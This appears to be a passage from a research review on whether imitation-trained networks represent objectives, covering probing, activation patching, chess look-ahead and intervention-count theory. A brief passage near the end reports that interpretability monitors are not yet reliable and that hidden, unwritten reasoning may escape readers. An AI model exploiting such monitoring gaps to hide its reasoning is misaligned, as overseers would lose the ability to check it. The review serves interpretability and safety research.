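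The network probably keeps a variable for the current subgoal and uses it. The variable changes with the demonstrator's aim and works across new layouts and new orders, so it meets most of the criteria for a represented objective. The results don't establish the remaining criterion, ranking. A variable with four settings could be a switch between four destinations, and the results don't show what the network would choose if the current destination were missing.

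### Why a fixed objective leaves a probe nothing to track

Kobayashi and colleagues' demonstrator changed its subgoal several times in every recording, and this variety is what made the subgoal worth encoding. Suppose the cheese is to the left and a cracker is to the right, and the demonstrator wants cheese on half the days. An imitator that ignores the day can do no better than give each direction 50%, which costs it $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per prediction under the usual loss. One that has worked out from earlier moves that this is a cheese day can predict "left" with certainty, at no cost. In general, the most that tracking the goal can save on each move is

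$$H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, G) = I(A; G \mid S)$$

where $S$ is the current picture, $A$ is the move, $G$ is the demonstrator's goal, and $H$ measures uncertainty.

If the demonstrator wants cheese every day, $G$ has only one value and the saving is zero. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, so the weights come to produce moves that lead to cheese, but training creates no pressure to form a state that would differ if the goal were different.

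When every recording carries the label "cheese", a probe that ignores the activity and always outputs "cheese" is right every time, whether the network is well trained or random. The planner from the cheese grid definitely represents an objective, but its stored value for cheese is always 1, so no probe could find it by correlation. An engineer could still test that value by changing it, but she would need another way to find it.

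When the demonstrator only ever had one objective, failure to find that objective with a probe is therefore no evidence that the imitator doesn't represent it. Researchers can instead compare separately trained networks. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the activity of networks that had learned with either sparse or dense loss functions, and took a sparse loss function as a sign of goal-directedness. But networks with different training differ in many ways, so a classifier that tells them apart may be using a difference unrelated to goals.

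The variety of demonstrators may also affect what kind of state the imitator learns. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained to infer a hidden numerical rule from examples. Transformers trained on up to about 64 different rules behaved like a predictor that chooses only among those rules, and they could not handle new ones. Training on enough different rules allowed them to handle new ones, even though the total number of training examples was the same. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising across several settings, including one with balls and urns.

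Numerical rules are only an analogy for objectives, but the analogy suggests that an imitator of demonstrators with four goals might learn to switch between those four, while one that has seen thousands of different rankings might learn an internal state that can also represent a new ranking.

### A language model on a grid

Language models learn largely by predicting text from people with many different aims. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a text grid, told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and asked for one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on seven-by-seven grids and 78.7% of the time on fifteen-by-fifteen grids. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

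They then added a key. In one set of grids, the agent needed it to open a door on the way to the goal. In another there was no door. A third set offered two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key needed for the door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
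| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

When there was no door, 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. A simpler possibility is that the model may be following its instructions slightly too readily. The prompt for these tests includes fairly long instructions for picking up keys, and a statement in bold that the model must get the key before it can open a door. The moves alone don't show whether the agent slightly values keys or goes towards them out of habit.

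Arghal and colleagues tested what the model represented about the grid by training probes to predict each cell's contents from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A small neural network was right for roughly 70–75% of cells, but a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The neural network located the goal and the agent well but walls poorly. It also tended to label several neighbouring cells as the goal, though its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position. Probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

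The decoded maps can help test whether the agent's wrong moves were still aimed at the goal, since an agent that represents the goal in the wrong place may walk the wrong way while trying to reach it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This figure needs a baseline, because when the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so even a badly mistaken map would make many errors look optimal. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded maps and about 87% on the real ones, so the model evidently encoded information about the grid that the probe missed.

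Arghal and colleagues get a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the goal and the agent at once. But with ten candidates, almost any move is likely to be optimal for one of them, so some improvement was guaranteed.

They also tried to decode the model's plan. A decoder that had to output ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A larger decoder did no better overall, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself. But the model's next move is normally fixed once it has reasoned, so a decoder that misses a third of those moves recovers plans imperfectly.

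The most discouraging result came from patching, in which Arghal and colleagues copied the model's activity from one run into another. The two runs used grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right in both. Copying activity at a single layer changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs, which covered three layers and four places in the text. Copying it at all layers at once did change the move. In a control where the same move was right in both grids, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

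The successful patches are limited evidence, because overwriting every layer's activity for the grid text amounts to showing the model a different grid. The failures may mean that the information is spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues think. Or they may have happened because a model can often still get the original information from elsewhere in the text, including its own written reasoning, when a patch changes only one layer at one place. These experiments have not shown that the model makes its choices using the maps and plans that the probes read.

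Even if they had, a map would not show that the model represents an objective. The prompt marks a square with a G and includes an instruction to go there, which is the same in every run of the main test. A probe that finds the G identifies a location, like the cheese's column in the grid rule. To look for a ranking, researchers would need prompts that vary which of several objects the agent should prefer, and then grids without the preferred object.

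### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search. One output of the network, the policy, gives a probability for each legal move. The search explores continuations and returns most often to the moves that look best. Training adjusts the policy to match the share of visits that each move received. If the search spent 80% of its visits on a knight move, the policy should give that move a probability of 80%. The most studied version learned from records of searches guided by an earlier model, so it imitates a program that searches, as do the chess networks trained on Stockfish's judgements.

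The search always has the same objective, winning, so a probe for it would have no variation to detect. A plan changes with the position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in the policy network with the search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, each with a single winning line. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of the first move.

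The researchers patched in activity from slightly altered positions, choosing alterations that affected the strong network's choice of move much more than the weak one's. Overwriting the activity at the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

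Jenner and colleagues also found a likely route for this information. One *attention head*, a part of a layer that carries information between squares, often carried it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Zeroing the single number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

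This is much better evidence of use than probing alone, though it covers only difficult puzzles that the network gets right, and it doesn't reveal the algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines. Patching and probing both detected the fifth move, and there were faint signs of the seventh. The head that Jenner and colleagues found responded when two successive moves landed on one square and the next landed elsewhere, whether this happened early or late in the line.

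Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which it was about evenly split between two first moves. Disturbing the square where the third move of one line lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, much as a player who spots a flaw in one plan turns to another.

But the network used different heads for different kinds of position, and one mattered most when checkmate was near. Cruz says that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A search routine like the cheese planner's would treat all positions alike, so the network may well be between the planner and the rule. It does at least represent future moves and use them to choose the present one, which a rule that responds only to the current position need not do.

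### Solutions found and not played

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions where Leela's policy network looks ahead and finds the winning move but doesn't play it. They determined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing that layer's activity through the usual output stage.

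Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzles* for those where the right move ranked first partway through the network but not at the end. After filtering puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead, one that captures nothing and gives no check.

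The look-ahead was still working in these positions. Patching the landing square of the third move and cutting the link in the attention head each had the same kind of effect as before. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safety. They scored moves with Stockfish's older, hand-written measures of features such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers shifted towards safer play. They then steered the network at one late layer to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

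In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had got right. Bold moves tend to solve puzzles, so some of the recovery probably comes from making the network bolder in general. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles still suggests that caution was overriding moves the network had already found. The exact mechanism is unknown, and the causal tests cover only one network.

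The network didn't copy this caution from its demonstrator. Sandmann and colleagues ran the demonstrator, the search that had supplied the training targets, on these positions, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Such positions were probably absent from the training data, and the network applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. The mistake is informative because the demonstrator doesn't make it. An observer who saw only the quiet move would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network had missed the sacrifice, while one who knew only about the look-ahead would wrongly predict that the network plays it.

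Leela's network has another output, trained on the results of games, that estimates the chances of winning. This is about as explicit a ranking of outcomes as a network can have. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the positions after the right move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the right move was rated higher. The network can therefore rank the outcomes correctly while its policy picks the worse one, so in these positions the ranking fails the criterion of use. The complete engine does use these estimates in its search, and with enough search it finds the forgotten moves.

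## What internal evidence adds, and what it leaves open

The researchers who probed and patched imitators such as Leela's network had to judge how many interventions were enough. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many interventions are needed to support a claim about a system's mechanism, and when no number is enough.

In their theory, an experimenter has a set of actions. Each one puts the system into some state, lets it run and records part of what happens. An action may be purely behavioural, such as showing the box a grid, or it may record or overwrite internal activity. She wants to establish a claim, for instance that no more than three components carry the network's answer, and she accepts a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it if it is false. The cost depends on the *information distance* between the actual mechanism $\theta$ and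 the nearest mechanism $\theta'$ that would make the claim false:

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

Here $P_\theta^a$ gives the probabilities of the results of action $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials she spends on that action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per trial for $\theta$ over $\theta'$, measured as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For each way of dividing the trials among the actions, the formula uses the false-claim mechanism that is hardest to tell from the real one. It then uses the division that makes the two easiest to tell apart in this worst case.

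He and colleagues prove that any procedure that is sure to establish a true claim needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. As $\alpha$ gets smaller, an experimenter can approach this minimum even if she starts out knowing nothing about the mechanism. With a 5% limit on errors, the numerator is about 3.0. But if $D^*$ is zero, she can't establish the claim with a probability above $\alpha$, however many trials she runs.

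The sealed box is an example of this. The claim is that the box contains a represented objective, and the examiner's actions are the grids she can show it. If the box contains the 1.9-gigabyte table, the claim is false, but the box still responds to every five-by-five grid as the planner would. $D^*$ is therefore zero unless she can rule out the table on other grounds, such as its size. Otherwise, she needs new kinds of action to raise $D^*$ above zero.

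### Two networks with the same output

He and colleagues built two small networks of noisy on–off units to show how much internal evidence can add. One is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. Each of its four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and gets this right between 78% and 85% of the time. The other is a chain, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it and is right 69.7% of the time. The input is the state of the first unit, and the output is the state of one particular unit two steps later. In both networks the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, so trials that only set the input and read that output cannot distinguish the networks, however many are run.

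Recording one interior unit is enough to distinguish the chain from the recurrent network. In the chain, unit 2 copies only unit 1, but in the recurrent network it also depends on units 3 and 4, and tends to do the opposite of unit 1 if exactly one of those starts on. If an experimenter sets the starting states and records unit 2 one step later, through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, an average trial gives about 0.17 nats of evidence for the recurrent network when that is the true one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, or $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, then takes about 17 trials. It takes about four trials if she records all four units.

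He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a loop-free counterpart with the same input–output behaviour at that delay. The outputs match only at that delay, however, and in each pair they constructed, some other recording or intervention distinguishes the two networks.

Passive recording can also fail to distinguish between different networks. He et al. describe a network with five units, two of which are not recorded. Each unit has a fidelity between 0, if it ignores its inputs, and 1, if it never makes a mistake. The recorded data depend only on the product of the two hidden fidelities, so 0.8 and 0.4 give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording. Setting one of the hidden units once and then watching the others removes the ambiguity. Probes only record, which is another reason to follow them with interventions.

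### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Trained networks show the same gap between performance and mechanism. Thirty recurrent networks trained by He and colleagues, each with six hidden units, read binary digits and reported at every step whether the number of 1s so far was odd, all with 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried the running answer, the researchers used activation patching. After the first three digits of a sequence, they replaced the activity of a chosen set of hidden units with the same units' activity from a run on three other digits, called the donor digits. The patch succeeded if, after three more digits, the network gave the right answer for the donor digits followed by those three.

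They calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of digits. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen networks, and four units in one network. Such a set is a *circuit*, a part of the network that performs the task in question.

Circuit size depends partly on the 90% threshold. In another network, it dropped from four to three between two points in training because the best set of three had crossed the line, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%. The distance from the threshold also determines how expensive a claim is. If a set's true success rate is $\mu$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then

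$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

Six versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, illustrate this. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In one version, the best pair of attention heads carried the answer 97.5% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, the formula gives a minimum of 69 interventions, and the procedure needed a median of 391. In the version that OpenAI released, no pair met the threshold, and the best set of three succeeded 90.5% of the time. The minimum there is about 21,000 interventions, and the procedure needed about 94,000. Trusting a test of only 100 prompts per set is risky, because in these models claims that were false by half a percentage point passed such a test 38% of the time.

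He and colleagues then tried their procedure on seven newer language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the sentences about giving, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before the main test, they wrote down their claims, all of the form "at most $k$ heads are enough", and predicted a range for the number of interventions each would need. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of these numbers fell within the predicted range.

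Showing that no smaller set of heads would do took more computation, because each smaller set had to be ruled out. Ruling out all pairs took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. This was feasible often enough to determine the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized one used exactly two heads for this and the other two used exactly three.

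### Which parts carry the answer, and what a state means

The 220 claims concern where the answer passes through the network. Suppose an experimenter copies the activity of some heads from a prompt whose answer is John into one whose answer is Mary, and the model then gives John a higher probability than Mary. The copied activity carried something that determines the answer. That could be the name John, its place in the sentence, or a nearly finished decision to write it, and the test succeeds in all three cases.

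On the grid, the same test would succeed with both the rule's stored column for the cheese and the planner's stored value for cheese, provided that the copied activity came from a run that called for a different move. It would even succeed with a unit just before the output that holds only the chosen move. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers must consider what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. The problem is milder when an intervention shows that the network uses the information, but researchers still have to say what the information is.

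The theory could be applied to claims about meaning. The procedure requires only a sequence of successes and failures, and He and colleagues note that it would work unchanged for patterns of activity spread over many units. An examiner could define success as "after this change, the box goes to the food that the new ranking puts first among those on the grid". She could establish that a particular change to a network's activity succeeds in more than 90% of layouts. Whether this would show that the network has a stored ranking depends on which other mechanisms could succeed as often, and she can't determine that from the statistics.

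### Many explanations for one network

The most direct evidence that internal data can fit rival mechanisms comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria would single out one algorithm and one place in the network where it runs.

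They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed, and found 85. They then tried to assign each unit in these circuits a logical step consistent with its activity. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 such assignments. For example, a unit's activity might be 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The unit computes "or" if the dividing line between false and true is set between 0 and 1, and "and" if it is set between 1 and 2.

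Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units whose activity matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always produced the same output. They found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

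As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four made no clear difference. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with the complete earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

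Some of these explanations may not conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network with redundant parts could run the algorithm in both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for, and the effect of extra tasks suggests that fewer explanations fit richer behaviour. But two different algorithms that both pass every intervention do conflict, and nobody has shown that such cases disappear in large models.

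*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A match found without restricting the translation therefore doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm. Intuitively, a sufficiently complicated translation can carry out the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can compare two columns that the network never compares.

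Most researchers therefore allow only linear translations, a convenient limit that may be wrong. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists think linear translations between brains and models are still too permissive, while others think they are needlessly restrictive. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences stored them in a clearly non-linear way. The paper reports no known case of this for a variable that a pretrained large language model uses. This gives the linear assumption some support, though researchers have mostly looked for linear variables.

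### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network's behaviour, and several may do that equally well. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different quantities but make identical predictions. For those who want a single true explanation, the paper considers stricter standards. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single one out in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for every part of the network, including those left out of the circuit, and to test it against several criteria at once.

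The pragmatic view is too lenient for deciding whether an imitator represents an objective. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about interventions that activate normally dormant pathways, in which one side replied that the resulting explanations still predict and control the network. That may be so, but a dormant pathway doesn't influence what the network does without intervention, so steering an imitator through one installs a goal rather than showing that the imitator already had it.

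Requiring a unique explanation is too strict. The examiner doesn't need to know which of 910,000 descriptions of a network is right if all of them include a state that ranks outcomes and helps choose the action. If even one plausible description lacks such a state, she needs another test, one where that description and the others predict different results.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. Their method alters parts of each network that don't affect the task, producing variants that should work the same way. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's. The score is near 1 if a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

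Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each, they had 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

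An examiner could use the method by building some networks known to contain a planner and others known to contain a reactive rule, then checking which kind the imitator resembles. She would have to be right about which parts of the imitator don't matter, which is a claim about its mechanism. The evidence from Leela suggests that the imitator might also resemble neither.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has also moderated its ambitions for explaining networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that behaviour is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving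 problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if it misreads many individual states, because a warning can prompt a closer look. But a researcher needs a more reliable reading to show that a particular state in a network is an objective.

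### A paired design on the grid

Suppose the sealed box turns out to be a trained network and the examiner may now open it. It learned from a demonstrator whose ranking of cheese, crackers and nuts changed from day to day, so training gave it a reason to keep track of that ranking. Probes have found two interesting states. One varies with the location of the food that the box is heading for, and the other varies with the demonstrator's ranking. The examiner considers three mechanisms:

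- The *table* has memorised moves for the layouts in its training data.
- The *rule* has a switch for the day's favourite food. It stores where that food is and gets there by reacting to what is around it.
- The *planner* stores a value for each food and searches for a path to the best one available.

She gives each a probability of one third and plans three tests. In the first, she tests the box on layouts that were not in its training data. In the second, she overwrites the stored location with that of another cell and sees whether the box goes there. In the third, she picks a day when the demonstrator ranks cheese first, crackers second and nuts last. She removes the cheese, raises the stored value of nuts above that of crackers, and sees whether the box goes to the nuts. In the second and third tests, she runs each layout twice, once with the internal change and once without it, so that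 nothing else can explain a difference. The third test is an internal version of devaluation, without the risk that information about the food never changes the stored value.

The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. Each is the chance of getting the result if the box contains that mechanism:

| Result | Table | Rule | Planner | Probability of planner afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
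| The box makes the right moves in new layouts | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49.7% |
| Changing the stored location redirects it | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50.0% |
| Changing the stored value redirects it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 88.9% |

To update, she multiplies each mechanism's probability by the number in its column and rescales so that the three add up to 1. After the first test, the planner has

$$\frac{0.9}{0.01 + 0.9 + 0.9} \approx 0.497$$

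The rule has the same, and the table has fallen to about 0.6%. The second test leaves the rule and the planner level, because both use a stored location to decide where to go. Only the third separates them:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.889$$

In the theory of He and colleagues, the information distance between the rule and the planner is zero in the first two tests, so repeating those tests would never tell the two apart. If 0.8 and 0.1 were the success rates of independent trials, the third test would supply about 1.36 nats of evidence per trial when the planner is the true mechanism. By the same formula, the minimum number of trials needed to identify the planner with a 5% limit on errors would be only two or three, but the 0.1 is difficult to justify.

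### What the 89% depends on

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the planner is eight times as likely as the rule to pass the third test. The planner's chance of passing is set at 0.8, not closer to 1, because an intervention may change only part of a state that is spread over many units, and because a network can rank outcomes correctly without acting on the ranking, as Leela's does in some positions. The rule's chance is set at 0.1 because the intervention might happen to trigger a direct habit of walking to nuts. If the examiner thought such habits likely and gave the rule 0.4, the probability of the planner would end at 67%, and if the rule were given 0.8, it would stay at 50%.

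The starting probabilities also matter. If she had first considered the rule ten times as likely as the planner, the same three results would give the planner a probability of 44%. Nor can she reach certainty by repeating the value test in a hundred more layouts and multiplying the odds by eight each time. A rule that passed in one layout would probably pass in most of the others for the same reason, so the later results add much less than the first.

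How she found the state is just as important. The calculation assumes that she picked out one state as the stored ranking before she saw what changing it would do. Suppose instead that she tries 20 states until one of them redirects the box to the nuts, and that in a rule network each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The probability that at least one works is then

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

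For a planner with one real ranking state among the 20, it is about 0.97. The search would therefore raise the probability that the network is a planner only from 50% to 53%. Méloux and colleagues found that states fitting a given interpretation can be very common. She can guard against lucky matches by choosing the state on some layouts and testing it on others, but this doesn't help if the state really does redirect a rule-based network for some other reason.

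She may also have left out a mechanism. One possibility is a *switchboard*, which has a separate reactive rule for each of the six possible rankings of three foods and a state that selects among them. If it does as well as the planner in all three tests, and all four mechanisms start out equally probable, the planner and the switchboard each end at 47%. With three foods, there may be little difference between a switchboard and a stored ranking. With ten foods, the switchboard would need millions of rules, and a limit on the network's size would count heavily against it. A box that stores the ranking only to predict the demonstrator would also pass the tests, and it counts as a planner here.

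### Results that would count against the planner

If changing the stored location redirects the box but changing the stored value doesn't, the evidence favours the rule. The chance of that failure is 0.9 for the rule and 0.2 for the planner, so the planner's probability falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.9} \approx 18\%$$

The location test is useful because it shows that the examiner's method of changing activity works in this network, even though its success doesn't favour either mechanism. If neither change had any effect, as when single-layer patches failed to alter the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, the method might be at fault, and she should conclude very little about the box.

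In the third test, the box can also choose the food whose value the examiner raised and still give evidence against a planner. With ten foods there are 45 pairs to choose between. Suppose she raises the stored value of the last-ranked food until it is in fifth place. In a planner, this food should now win against the five foods it has overtaken and still lose to the four above it, and the other 36 choices should stay the same. If it wins against all nine, her change has probably set a switch for the favourite food. If many of the other 36 choices change too, she has disturbed something other than the value of that food. Either result would lower the probability that the box contains a planner.
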